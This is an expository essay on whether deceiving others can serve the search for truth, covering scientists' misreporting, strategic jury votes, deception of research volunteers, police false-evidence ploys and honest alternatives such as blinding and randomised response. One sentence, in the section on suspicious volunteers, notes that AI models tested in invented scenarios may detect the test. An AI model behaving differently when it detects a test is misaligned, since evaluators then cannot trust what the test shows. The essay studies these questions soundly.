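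A truth-seeker's temptation to lie thus depends on her influence. Suppose scholar 3 is one of 21 scholars, and the other 20 honestly report studies that are each right 60 per cent of the time. The chance that the other 20 split evenly is about 12 per cent, so her expected gain from lying is 0.12 × 0.4, or about 0.047, slightly less than the cost. A famous scientist whose paper will sway others has much more to gain. Bright warns that a truth motive could make fraud more tempting for the scientists whose errors spread furthest.

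The No Insecurity theorem covers scholars who are almost certain that their own studies are right. Among them, truth-seekers and mixed scholars never have an incentive to misreport, because they only want to promote the answer they found. Credit-seekers may still misreport to join the winning side. Bright doesn't recommend such confidence, since these scholars would trust their own result even if they expected everyone else in the field to report the opposite.

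### Correcting misleading data openly

Bright takes an example from the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, makers of scientific atlases for fields such as botany and crystallography often drew an ideal or average form instead of a specimen exactly as they saw it. They feared that readers would mistake the specimen's peculiarities for typical features. Like scholar 3, they reported something other than what they had observed so that readers would form true beliefs.

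But Bright notes that the atlas makers could be open about this, because other scientists considered it good practice. A reader who knows that a drawing shows a typical plant won't be deceived about the specimen the artist used. The example shows that truth-seekers have had the motive for a noble lie but could act on it without deceiving anyone.

In the model, Scholar 3 can announce only K or J. If she could stay silent and a coin toss broke the tie, she would expect 0.5, which is better than the 0.3 she gets from reporting J but worse than the 0.7 she gets from lying. If she could publish the J result together with the earlier evidence for K, and readers weighed both correctly, they would settle on K and she would expect 0.7 without risking a penalty. The noble lie is therefore useful only if readers can't or won't weigh her evidence.

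For the lie to help, the scientist must also be right to doubt her study. If the evidence supports a credence of only 0.4 in K, her lie lowers the chance of a correct consensus from 0.6 to 0.4. Bright allows that noble lies might benefit science overall if scientists were very reliable at recognising misleading results. Even then, other researchers would lose the chance to find out why her study favoured J.

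### Voting against one's own evidence

Economists and political scientists had already studied a similar problem in juries. The Condorcet jury theorem states that a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter if the voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Austen-Smith and Banks, in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996), noted that most proofs assume everyone votes sincerely, meaning for the option their own evidence favours. They showed that it is not always rational for everyone to vote sincerely, even when all the voters want the better option to win. A vote changes the result only when the other votes are evenly balanced, so a voter should consider what would probably be true in that case.

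Suppose that all three scholars in Bright's example start with a credence of 0.78 in K and run studies that are right 60 per cent of the time. If they all report honestly, the majority is right 65 per cent of the time. If they all announce K whatever they find, the consensus is right 78 per cent of the time. Misreporting helps because counting votes ignores the evidence behind their initial credence. A reader who combined that evidence with three honest reports would also be right 78 per cent of the time, and would know what the studies found. The majority becomes more reliable as more scholars report honestly. With 21 honest scholars, it would be right about 83 per cent of the time, whereas always announcing K would still be right only 78 per cent of the time.

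In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) studied juries that must be unanimous to convict. Suppose three jurors want only a correct verdict. Guilt and innocence are equally likely at first, and each juror has private evidence that is right 70 per cent of the time. A juror whose evidence suggests innocence can affect the verdict only if both others vote to convict. If they are voting on their evidence, two of the three pieces of evidence then point to guilt, so her credence in guilt should be 0.7. She therefore has a reason to vote against her evidence.

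If every juror reasons this way, a vote to convict becomes weaker evidence of guilt. In equilibrium, a juror whose evidence suggests innocence votes to convict about 31 per cent of the time. The verdict is then correct 68 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the 66 per cent under sincere voting with the same rule. But the chance of convicting an innocent defendant rises from 2.7 to 14 per cent. With twelve jurors it is 21 per cent, whereas sincere voting would almost never convict the innocent. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that a unanimity rule can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals highly probable, and that a larger jury can make wrongful conviction more likely.

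A simple majority of three sincere jurors would be right 78.4 per cent of the time, so changing the rule improves accuracy much more than strategic voting does. Letting jurors talk before they vote may also help. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication and mistrials to the model and identifies conditions under which sincere voting is again an equilibrium and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other voting rule.

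In the laboratory experiments of *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, a large fraction of subjects under a unanimity rule voted for the equivalent of conviction when their private information pointed to innocence. The theory explained individual votes well but was less successful at predicting the groups' decisions. Strategic voting is not necessarily deceptive, because a juror's vote helps to choose a verdict and doesn't report what her evidence showed, and jurors who understand one another's strategy won't infer too much from a vote. Scholar 3, however, deceives because readers take her paper as a report of her own study.

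### The price of agreement

If three independent judges are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 0.441. If two of them copy the first, the majority is right only when the first judge is, which is 70 per cent of the time. The group is then less accurate because it has lost two independent opinions, even though each copier is as accurate as before.

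Copying can also be the most accurate choice for the person copying. In an example from Zollman's *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), people each draw three marbles from a bag and take turns announcing whether they think it contains more red or more blue. The fourth person has drawn two blue marbles and one red, but has heard three people say "red". The first of them must have drawn at least two reds, so red is level or ahead in their six marbles combined. The other two announcements slightly favour red, so the fourth person also says "red". Later people reason the same way, and the group can settle on the wrong colour even if all the draws together pointed to the right one. Nobody lies, since they all announce what they now believe, but the announcements no longer reveal the draws. Zollman reports that laboratory groups make similar mistakes, and that subjects who stick to their own information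 benefit those who come after them.

This loss of information is also a reason to doubt Bright's suggestion that fraud by scholars who can't sway the consensus is relatively harmless. Suppose that K and J were equally likely at first, each study is right 70 per cent of the time, and two scholars have honestly reported K. A third finds J but announces K to join the winning side, which would have won anyway. A reader who thinks that three independent studies agree will have a credence of 0.93 in K, when the actual results support only 0.70. The reader's expected Brier penalty is then 0.26, compared with 0.21 if the third scholar had reported honestly and 0.25 if the reader had ignored all three studies.

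Later simulations also suggest that social influence can reduce a group's accuracy. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), raising voters' average competence may not make a majority more accurate if it also makes their votes more alike. In *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026), simulated agents who want to agree with their neighbours sometimes act against their own beliefs. As the pressure to conform increases, their actions become less correlated with the truth. In one simulation, based on a network of members of Congress, most agents in one cluster had identified the truth but acted as if they hadn't. These agents misled each other to fit in, which made the group less accurate.

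### Keeping a rival theory alive

In other models, researchers get evidence only by acting, and a community can learn more when its members know less about each other's results. Researchers choose between theories or treatments as a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown odds. If everyone sees the better option do badly at first by chance, they may all abandon it and never find out that it was better. For example, an influential but flawed study in 1954 convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and the theory that bacteria cause ulcers did not recover until the 1980s.

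The remedy is transient diversity, a period in which different people keep testing different options before the group agrees. Zollman's review lists several ways to maintain it. Scientists can communicate with fewer colleagues, start with unreasonably strong opinions, ignore certain groups or have a bias towards evidence that fits their views. None of these requires a false report. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* lists transmission noise as a useful mechanism. This comes closest to false reporting because it introduces errors into what people hear, but nobody chooses the errors in order to mislead.

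A false report could have a similar effect. Suppose that an established treatment works half the time, and a new one works either 60 or 40 per cent of the time. Doctors initially consider these two possibilities equally likely. They share their results and use the new treatment as long as their credence that it is better is at least 0.5, so they drop it as soon as reported failures outnumber reported successes. The outcome depends on how the first doctor to see a failure reports it.

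| First failure | Chance of keeping the new treatment if it is better | Average number of trials before dropping it if it is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Reported honestly | 33% | 5 |
| Not reported | 56% | 10 |
| Reported as a success | 70% | 15 |

In this invented example, lying works better than silence, and silence works better than honesty, provided that finding a better treatment is worth the extra failures. But the doctors could get exactly the same outcome as lying by agreeing to continue until failures outnumber successes by three, and they would know the real results throughout. If ten doctors each secretly reported their first failure as a success, a worse treatment would stay in use for about a hundred trials on average.

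The doctors might not reach such an agreement, because each would prefer that someone else test the less promising treatment. For this reason, Zollman describes exploration as a public good, and individuals may do too little of it. A lie could persuade them to do more, which is the strongest case for deception in these models. But paying some researchers to test unpopular options would have the same benefit without misinforming anyone.

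Honest agents can also explore more by changing how they learn from each other. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, groups whose members copied a randomly chosen better solution could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one they knew of. In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) compared network density with community size, the strength of initial beliefs, methods of learning and weak ties between groups. They found that reducing communication is only one way to make a community more accurate, and that gains in accuracy often take a lot of resources. Zollman adds that diversity has little benefit when a problem is easy, and that some ways of preserving it are likely to cause lasting polarisation.

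Withholding opinions can leave part of a community with the wrong theory. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates a debate between the oxygen theory of combustion and the older theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. Eight agents observed how much gas a burning material absorbed, and eight observed how its mass changed. The gas measurements fitted both theories, while the increase in mass favoured oxygen. The agents shared honestly in every condition. When they shared what they expected to observe under each theory but not which theory they favoured, the gas observers came to favour phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups favoured oxygen.

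Some network models include deliberate deception, but by agents who want the network to reach the wrong conclusion. In *Deception in Social Learning*, Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues (2021) show that such agents, who blend in with the rest of the network, can succeed even when they don't know which conclusion is right. A truth-seeker who misreports results in support of a mistaken theory could do similar damage by accident. Her report might also be hard to withdraw. Zollman describes a model by Travis LaCroix and colleagues in which only people who have already accepted a false claim pass on its retraction, so the retraction spreads less widely than the claim.

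### Publishing a conclusion one does not believe

Scholar 3 would have less reason to misreport if readers did not expect scientists to believe their published conclusions. Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, argue that readers should not expect this. In their example, a scientist named Zahra follows the best methods of her field and arrives at a surprising hypothesis. She knows the existing research, on balance, counts against it, and she doesn't fully believe it. She publishes a paper arguing for it anyway, and later work shows that it is false. Dang and Bright think she did what a scientist should do.

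Their historical case is the physicist William Henry Bragg. From 1907 to 1912, he argued in print that X-rays and gamma rays consist of neutral pairs of charged particles, although he knew of strong evidence for a rival wave theory. In a private letter in 1910, he called his theory only the best model available. This suggests he wasn't fully convinced, but not that he thought it was false. His critic Charles Barkla, who worked with lower-energy X-rays, found that they behaved like waves. Neither man's theory was right, but their conflicting results helped physicists discover that the way X-rays are produced affects their energy. If Bragg had deferred to the majority and reported results that fitted the wave theory, he would have hidden the conflict that helped lead to this discovery.

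Dang and Bright propose that a paper's conclusion should be one the author would be justified in believing if her only evidence were her own properly conducted study and the literature her field expects her to consult. By this standard, scholar 3 can publish J while believing K. If her paper states flatly that J is true, it contains a lie, but it doesn't deceive readers who know that a conclusion reports what a study supports and not what its author believes. In the noble lie, by contrast, she believes her conclusion, K, but deceives readers about her evidence.

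The norm also keeps reports independent, and that independence gave three judges their advantage over one. The norm fails if readers don't know about it. A layperson who follows specialist journals may take every conclusion as a sincere claim to knowledge, and Dang and Bright exclude statements to the public and policymakers from their argument. They also accept that scientists could avoid the problem by writing "according to our data", but they don't insist on it.

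### From models to real scientists

Bright's theorems compare the situations in which different scholars would have an incentive to misreport, but they don't show how often those situations arise. A truth-seeker could be tempted in fewer kinds of situation than a credit-seeker and still commit more fraud if those situations arose more often. Bright acknowledges that predicting the effect of a change in motives would require knowing what scientists expect their colleagues to publish. The model also assumes that scholars can publish whatever they report, whereas real journals may prefer striking results. Payoffs are all or nothing, so a truth-seeker in the model doesn't care whether the community is barely persuaded or wrongly certain.

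Network models can also show that something is possible without showing that it is common. Zollman notes that some laboratory experiments support the idea that limiting information can help groups solve difficult problems, but that many of the models' large-scale predictions remain untested. The models' simple rules about who talks to whom also leave out much of what scientists do when they disagree, such as asking for the data or repeating the experiment.

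Evidence of motive is hard to get because a false result that supports a scientist's favourite theory may also advance her career. Bright (2021), in *Why Do Scientists Lie?*, looks for the causes of fraud in scientific institutions, including some that otherwise help science succeed. *Cumulative advantage and the incentive to commit fraud in science* offers an explanation based on credit alone. High-status scientists gain further status more easily, so a dubious early success can be worthwhile over a career even if it wouldn't have been for one paper. Competition for scarce posts could also favour people who use questionable methods, even if those methods bring no benefit on average.

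## Deceiving people in order to learn from them: research volunteers and suspects

A researcher who gives volunteers a cover story is trying to answer a question by observing their behaviour, whereas a scientist who misreports her result wants to spread an opinion she already holds. The researcher learns something whatever the answer is, so she doesn't have to be right about it beforehand, as Alice had to be right about their religion for her plan to help Bob. She only has to be right about how the false belief will affect the volunteers' behaviour. An interrogator who lies to a suspect also wants to learn something, but he is often convinced from the start that the suspect is guilty, which makes him a worse judge of what the suspect then says.

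### Cover stories and the rules about them

Hertwig and Ortmann's *Deception in Experiments* describes two common reasons for deceiving volunteers. Some situations are too rare to wait for, so in 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané staged an epileptic seizure to see how the presence of other people affects someone's willingness to help. People may also change their behaviour if they know what a researcher is looking for, a reason that applied in the London conformity experiment.

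Economists who use deception often have a more technical reason. They tell a volunteer that the offers in a bargaining game come from another person, when they actually come from a computer, so that the volunteer gets exactly the offer the economists want to study.

Deception is common in psychology experiments. One list names 25 of the field's most influential experiments, and according to *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report*, at least half of them involved deception or left volunteers grossly uninformed about the purpose. Hertwig and Ortmann found that 63 of the 117 studies published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* in 2002 used deception.

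The ethics code of the American Psychological Association allows deception if the study has significant value and no effective honest method is feasible. These conditions are close to a test of instrumental rationality, since they depend on how much the researchers would learn and whether they could learn it honestly. The code also forbids psychologists to deceive people about research reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Psychologists must explain the deception by the end of data collection and let volunteers withdraw their data. The association is revising the code.

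Experimental economists mostly forbid deception. Gneezy, in *Experimental methods* (2026), traces the norm to Vernon Smith and Charles Plott, who helped found the field, and notes that the journal *Experimental Economics* does not consider papers that use deception. Smith's main reason was moral, but economists also give two practical ones. Volunteers who expect lies may not believe the instructions or the promised payments, and one researcher's lies may make volunteers distrust the next researcher. Tim Cason, a former editor of the journal, used to joke that he might publish a paper that used deception but would reject any later paper from the same laboratory.

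The joke describes a conflict between one researcher's accuracy and everyone else's. In the invented example from the beginning, the cover story improved the researcher's expected Brier score by 0.128. Each percentage point added to the chance of detection raises a study's expected penalty by 0.0016. If her study makes volunteers one percentage point more likely to see through each of 100 similar studies, her colleagues' expected penalties rise by 0.16 in total, more than she gained. A truth-seeker would therefore still deceive if she cared only about her own question, but not if she cared about the whole field.

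Both disciplines usually distinguish false statements from silence. Hertwig and Ortmann find wide agreement that giving volunteers false information is deception but withholding the hypothesis is not. On the broader definition used here, silence can also deceive if the researcher intends it to sustain a false belief. Gneezy, who also uses a broad definition, concludes that experimental economists object to lying but accept some forms of deception.

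### What deceived volunteers do next

In a mock jury study, one of the six jurors had an epileptic seizure that was not staged. Three of the other five later said they had wondered whether it was real, and two looked for hidden observers even as they helped. The only person who helped promptly had never taken a psychology course. Hertwig and Ortmann point out that a researcher studying altruism could have mistaken this suspicion for the reluctance to help that Darley and Latané reported.

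They also reviewed 14 studies that compared conformity in volunteers who suspected deception and volunteers who did not. The suspicious volunteers conformed less in ten studies, and there was no significant difference in the other four. The effects were medium to large. For example, if unsuspecting volunteers follow the group on 40 per cent of trials and suspicious ones on 10 per cent, a sample in which a quarter are suspicious will average 32.5 per cent.

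Most of these studies measured suspicion afterwards, so the comparison doesn't prove that suspicion reduced conformity. Independent-minded people may be more likely both to resist the group and to doubt the experimenter. Experiments that created the suspicion are better evidence, but their results were mixed. Volunteers often behaved differently if they received detailed tip-offs or were told that the experimenter would definitely deceive them, but a general warning that some experiments involve deception usually made no difference.

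Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008), in *To deceive or not to deceive*, tested whether deception in one study affects the next. They recruited 261 people at Berkeley for a trust game. One player decides how much of $20 to send to a partner, the experimenters triple that amount, and the partner decides how much to return. In half the sessions, the partner was secretly a computer program that imitated earlier human players. The researchers revealed this at the end. Some weeks later, a different researcher invited everyone to a new study.

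| Later behaviour | Not deceived | Deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Returned, all volunteers | 58% | 51% |
| Returned, women | 66% | 43% |
| Returned, men | 48% | 65% |
| Made inconsistent choices between gambles | 3% | 14% |
| Refused to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 65% | 68% |

The overall difference in return rates was not statistically significant, although Gneezy's summary says that significantly fewer deceived people came back. Deception made women less likely to return, and this was the only difference in return rates that remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Women made up 65 per cent of the returning volunteers who had not been deceived and 52 per cent of those who had been. A later researcher could therefore get a different answer because a different group of people came back, even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

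Later studies have found less harm. Barrera (2012), in *Much Ado About Deception*, reports one experiment on people who had been deceived themselves and another on people who had only been exposed to deception indirectly. Neither suggested that deception significantly affects the validity of results. The Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive* describes a study by Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch (2019), who had more than 600 people play standard economic games without any deception. People who had experienced deception in earlier research were no more likely to be suspicious, and suspicious people played much like everyone else. The researchers calculated from the data that suspicion was over 30 times more likely to have had no effect than to have had one.

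Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser (2022), in *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior*, tested the kind of lie used in London. They asked 927 online workers to flip a coin ten times and paid them for each winning result they reported. In a second study, 1,209 people reported a single roll of a die. The researchers told some participants that the study was about honesty, gave others incomplete information, and gave a third group a false purpose. In the die study, they told a fourth group that the research was about "Juggling Clowns", to make them suspicious.

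People cheated in every group, but only a little. In the coin study they claimed an average of 58 per cent of the maximum payment, when honest reports would have earned about 50 per cent. Rahwan and colleagues found no robust evidence that the stated purpose affected how much people cheated, even in the group that heard about clowns. However, only 11 per cent of the people in the die study said they had never experienced deception in research. If deception had already changed how people on the platform behave, one more false purpose might have had little effect.

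These results are easier to reconcile if suspicion changes behaviour only when people doubt the belief that drives it. Someone who suspects that the other group members work for the experimenter has less reason to trust their judgement or fear their disapproval, so she conforms less. But a participant who doubts the stated purpose of a coin-flipping task can still earn five cents by falsely claiming a win. Researchers who test AI models in invented scenarios have a similar problem if a model detects that it is being tested.

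The findings of Rahwan and colleagues weaken both the case against giving volunteers a false purpose and the case for it. People who received incomplete information, or even heard the true purpose, were about as honest as those who heard a false one, so lying about the purpose gave the researchers no advantage. Rahwan and colleagues also describe a 1970s study of conformity in which telling volunteers the real purpose did not change the results, and half of those who heard a false purpose were suspicious. That study involved only 120 women at one university, so it doesn't show that the London researchers could have announced their topic, but it does show that they could have tested whether they needed the cover story.

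When researchers debrief volunteers by explaining the deception afterwards, they correct the volunteers' false beliefs but also reveal that researchers lie. In one experiment, researchers told only half of the volunteers about the deception. That half became more suspicious than the rest, and the difference remained three months later. A researcher has a reason to debrief volunteers if she cares about the accuracy of their beliefs, but may have a reason not to if she cares only about future experiments.

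### Fictitious applicants

Economists make an exception for audit studies, which measure discrimination by sending invented or trained applicants to real employers, landlords or sellers. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. They randomly assigned similar résumés names common among either white or Black Americans. Résumés with white-sounding names got about one reply for every 10 sent, and those with Black-sounding names got about one for every 15.

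Deception is especially useful here because employers have a reason to hide discrimination and may not know that they discriminate. A study of real applicants would have to separate the effect of a name from differences in education and experience, whereas randomly assigning names to made-up applications does this directly. The employer falsely believes that the applicant exists, but this should not favour one name over another.

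Gneezy notes that such lies can do more harm than lies in a laboratory, because a car salesman who serves a pretend customer may lose a real one. Employers who received many false applications could also become suspicious of unfamiliar applicants. If they then ignored applications from people they couldn't verify, real applicants without connections would suffer, and later audit studies would measure this suspicion as well as discrimination.

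In 2019, Judd Kessler, Corinne Low and Colin Sullivan published an honest alternative to sending employers fictitious applications. They showed employers résumés that the employers knew were invented, and used the ratings to match them with real job-seekers. Employers had reason to rate the résumés carefully and honestly, because otherwise they would get worse matches. The method can also measure how much employers like a candidate, while an audit study usually records only whether they reply. But employers know that researchers will see their ratings and may take more care to appear fair, so fictitious applications are still better for some questions, particularly how employers treat applicants when they don't think anyone is watching.

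### False evidence and bluffs

American police may lie to suspects about the evidence against them, for example by saying that a witness has identified them or that their fingerprints were on the weapon. The lie is meant to convince a guilty person that denial is hopeless. The tactic is based on the assumption that an innocent person will know the evidence is false or mistaken and keep denying the crime.

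In 1996 Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel tested whether innocent people hold out when accused. Students typed letters that another student read aloud, after a warning that pressing the ALT key would crash the computer. The computer crashed anyway, and the experimenter falsely accused each typist of pressing the key. The student reading the letters worked for the experimenters, and said either that she had seen the typist press the key or that she had seen nothing.

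When the typing was slow and there was no false witness, 35 per cent of the students signed a confession. When it was fast and the witness claimed to have seen the mistake, every student signed. In the second group, 65 per cent came to believe that they had made the mistake, and 35 per cent invented details of how it happened. The lie damaged the evidence it was meant to obtain, because these students were reporting what the false witness had led them to believe.

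In a 2003 replication by Robert Horselenberg and colleagues, 82 per cent of students confessed falsely even though confessing meant losing money. In later versions, fewer people confessed falsely when the accusation was less plausible. The accusation was of pressing a key, which is easy to do by accident without noticing, so these figures are weak evidence of how many innocent people would confess to a murder. But they refute the assumption that only guilty people confess under such pressure.

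A bluff is a milder tactic in which the interrogator claims to have evidence that has yet to be tested, without saying what it will show. The Journalist's Resource describes experiments by Jennifer Perillo and Kassin, published in 2011, that compared bluffs with false evidence. In the computer version, according to Washington Monthly, the bluff was a claim that every keystroke had been recorded and could be checked later. About a quarter of innocent students confessed with no ploy, about four in five with a false witness, and nearly nine in ten with a bluff.

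The bluff works on innocent people because they expect the recording to clear them, so signing now seems an easy way to end an unpleasant conversation. Perillo and Kassin's students gave explanations of this kind. Interrogators have almost the opposite reason in mind, that a guilty suspect fears what the recording will show. In another of Perillo and Kassin's experiments, on cheating, a bluff again produced more false confessions, but nearly all of the guilty students confessed with or without it, so the bluff could hardly add true confessions and mostly added false ones.

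### What a confession is worth after a ploy

Russano (2005) developed a way to compare guilty and innocent people directly. Students worked on some logic problems together and others alone. An accomplice of the researchers asked some students for help with a problem they were supposed to solve alone, and many broke the rule by helping. An interrogator who did not know who was guilty then accused each student of cheating. In some sessions he minimised the offence by expressing sympathy and offering excuses, in others he offered a deal, and in others he did both.

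The last column below shows what credence in guilt a confession supports if half of all suspects are guilty.

| Tactic | Guilty who confessed | Innocent who confessed | Credence in guilt after a confession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46% | 6% | 0.88 |
| Deal | 72% | 14% | 0.84 |
| Minimisation | 81% | 18% | 0.82 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 0.67 |

These tactics need not involve false evidence, but the calculation is the same for a lie. Let *p* be the interrogator's initial credence in guilt, *g* the share of guilty suspects who confess and *i* the share of innocent suspects who confess. By Bayes' rule, his credence after a confession should be

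*pg* / (*pg* + (1 − *p*)*i*).

In an invented example, half of all suspects are guilty. Under honest questioning, 50 per cent of the guilty and 5 per cent of the innocent confess; under a false-evidence ploy, 80 per cent and 20 per cent do. The ploy produces more true confessions, but the credence in guilt that a confession supports falls from 0.91 to 0.80, because guilty suspects are only four times as likely as innocent ones to confess under the ploy, compared with ten times under honest questioning.

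The ploy may still be a good way to find the truth, because denials are also evidence. After a denial, credence in guilt should be 0.34 under honest questioning and 0.20 under the ploy. Across both outcomes, the interrogator's expected Brier score (lower is more accurate) is 0.187 under honest questioning and 0.160 under the ploy. An interrogator who weighed all the evidence correctly would therefore learn more by lying, even though each confession would be weaker evidence of guilt.

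The advantage disappears if he treats every confession as proof (a credence of 1) and every denial as uninformative (a credence of 0.5). His expected score is then 0.206 with honest questions and 0.225 with the ploy. The lie also quadruples the share of innocent people who confess, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants a just verdict as well as an accurate belief.

Police may resemble this second interrogator more than the first. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) asked students and police investigators to judge whether recorded confessions were true or false. The students were generally more accurate, but the investigators were more confident and more inclined to believe the person was guilty. When the researchers told participants that half the confessions were false, the investigators lost this bias but became neither more accurate nor less confident.

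A confession may also lead to better evidence. Suppose the police lie to a suspect, he tells them where he hid the weapon, and they find it there. Their belief in his guilt then rests on the weapon and on his knowledge of where it was, which an innocent person could have only if he had learned it some other way. Lying to suspects is far more dangerous when the confession itself is the main evidence, or when interrogators reveal details of the crime that the suspect can then repeat.

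### Questioning without lies

John E. Reid & Associates, which trains interrogators in a widely used method, disputes in its *Research Review* how far laboratory results apply to real interrogations. The company has an interest in the answer, but it is right that an accusation of crashing a computer is much less serious than an accusation of murder. It also says that courts have generally reasoned that a lie about evidence is unlikely to make an innocent person confess. The experiments are direct evidence against that reasoning.

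In the leading American case, *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969), the Supreme Court held that police had not made a suspect's confession involuntary by falsely telling him that his cousin had confessed. American courts are stricter about some tactics, such as manufacturing evidence. Since 2021 Illinois, Oregon and several other states have restricted deception in interrogations of minors. German law forbids interrogators to deceive suspects. In 1987 an English court threw out a confession because police had lied to the suspect and his solicitor about finding his fingerprints. Kassin and Cleary (2025) review the research on how interrogation tactics lead innocent people to confess and recommend reforms.

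Police can get confessions without lying to suspects. Police in England and Wales have taught an information-gathering style of interviewing since the early 1990s. Interviewers ask open questions, let the suspect give a full account and then challenge any inconsistencies. Christian Meissner and colleagues combined the available experiments in 2014 and found that this style produced at least as many true confessions as accusatory questioning, and fewer false ones.

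One police interview technique is to withhold evidence at first. Suppose a thief has stolen a wallet from a briefcase in a shop, and police have found a suspect's fingerprints on the case. If they mention the fingerprints at once, a guilty suspect can invent an innocent reason for touching it. If they first ask what he did in the shop, he may say he never went near the briefcase, whereas an innocent person who moved it has little reason to hide that. Maria Hartwig and colleagues taught this method to Swedish police trainees in 2006. In 85 per cent of cases, trained interviewers correctly judged whether the suspect was lying, compared with 56 per cent for untrained interviewers.

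Withholding evidence from a suspect improves accuracy because guilty and innocent people tend to respond to it differently. The suspect may not realise how much the police know, but the police have not told him anything false, and an innocent suspect has nothing to fear from describing what he did. A false-evidence ploy, by contrast, puts pressure on both the guilty and the innocent.

### Solomon's problem

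In the Bible, two women come to King Solomon, each claiming to be the mother of the same baby. He orders his men to cut the child in two. One woman begs him to give the baby to her rival, and the other agrees to the cutting. Solomon gives the baby to the woman who begged. On the usual reading, he never meant to carry out the order, so he learned the truth by making both women believe a false threat.

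The trick works only because the impostor doesn't see what Solomon is testing. If she did, she would also beg him to spare the child, and he would learn nothing. Suppose he starts with a credence of 0.5 and half of all impostors would see through the test. He expects a Brier penalty of 0 when the trick works and 0.25 when it fails, for an average of 0.125. The story ends with all Israel hearing of the judgment, so the next impostor would probably know to beg for the child's life too. A famous deceptive experiment can spoil its method for later researchers in the same way.

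In 1989 the economists Jacob Glazer and Ching-to Albert Ma showed how Solomon could have found the mother without a trick. Economists describe the problem as giving a prize to whoever values it most. In a simple version, Anna and Beth both know who the mother is, but Solomon doesn't. The mother would pay up to 100 to have the child, and the impostor up to 40. Solomon knows these amounts and announces the following rules.

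1. He asks Anna whether the child is hers. If she says no, Beth gets the child and nobody pays.
2. If Anna says yes, he asks Beth. If Beth says that the child is not hers, Anna gets the child and nobody pays.
3. If Beth also claims the child, she gets it but must pay 70, and Anna must pay a fine of 5.

If Anna is the mother, Beth gives way because she will not pay 70 for something she values at 40, and Anna gets the child. If Beth is the mother, she would pay 70 if necessary. Anna can foresee this, and claiming the child would gain her nothing and lose her 5, so she admits the truth at once. In both cases the mother gets the child and nobody pays anything.

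Unlike Solomon's threat, which works when the impostor fails to understand him, Glazer and Ma's rules work when both women understand them perfectly, so he could use them again the next day on people who had watched. But the rules require more than the threat does. Solomon must know a price between the two women's valuations and be willing to enforce the payments. Both women must know who the mother is and trust each other to reason well, and the mother must be able to pay. If the impostor were so rich or so spiteful that she would pay 70, the rules would give her the child.

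### Honest substitutes

Many researchers need to keep volunteers from knowing something, but this does not require giving them a false belief. In a blinded drug trial, doctors tell patients their chances of receiving the drug or an inactive placebo, but not which one they are taking. The patients agree to this in advance. If a patient has an even chance of receiving the drug, he should have a credence of 0.5 that he is taking it, and the doctors have told him nothing false. The World Bank's *(Mis)Leading from Behind (the Scene)* similarly argues that using "mystery clients", researchers who pose as customers, is not deception if everyone knows the chance of meeting one.

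Researchers cannot answer every question by blinding. A patient who thinks he has an even chance of getting a drug may respond differently from one who is certain he has taken it, so a researcher studying the effect of that certainty may still be tempted to lie. Wendler acknowledges in *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research* that honest information can obstruct some research and make other research impossible.

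Consent to deception is a partial solution. Researchers can tell volunteers that they will be misled about something and will learn the details later. The researchers are then honest about their method, though the volunteers still acquire a false belief. The evidence on forewarning is encouraging, since vague warnings usually changed behaviour much less than specific ones. However, a warning would be less useful in an experiment like the one in London, where a volunteer could easily guess that the other three people were part of the deception.

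In economic games, researchers can openly mix real and artificial situations. Gneezy describes experiments by Catherine Eckel and Rick Wilson in which volunteers knew they would play against both a real opponent and a simulated one, and that only the game against the real opponent would count for money. This design lets researchers present a rare situation without claiming it is real. If volunteers can't tell which game counts, they have a reason to take each one seriously. Jamison and colleagues note that a similar technique could have replaced the deception in their first session, but they needed to deceive people because they were studying the effect of deception.

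In surveys of embarrassing or illegal behaviour, people may refuse to answer truthfully however well they understand the study. Since the 1970s, some psychologists have connected volunteers to a fake machine and told them it was an almost infallible lie detector. Volunteers who believe this have a reason to tell the truth, but the method works only if they don't find out that the machine is fake.

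Randomised response gives people a different reason to be honest, by making it impossible to tell what any one of them has done. The statistician Stanley Warner introduced the method in 1965. In a common later version, each person privately tosses a coin, then answers "yes" regardless of the truth if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. The interviewer never sees the coin, so a "yes" may mean only that it landed heads.

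Let *q* be the chance of an automatic "yes", *π* the share of people who have done the thing in question, and *λ* the share who answer "yes". Then

*λ* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*π*, so *π* = (*λ* − *q*)/(1 − *q*).

If 600 of 1,000 people answer "yes" and *q* is 0.5, the estimate is (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5, or 20 per cent. The researcher learns the rate for the whole group, but a particular person's "yes" should raise her credence that this person did it only from 0.20 to 0.33. Some of the "yes" answers are false, but they deceive nobody, because everyone knows the rules.

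The random answers make the estimate less precise. With 1,000 people its standard error is about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if everyone answered a direct question truthfully, and the researcher would need six times as many people to match that precision. But if half of the people who had done it denied it when asked directly, a direct survey would give an estimate of 10 per cent however many people it included.

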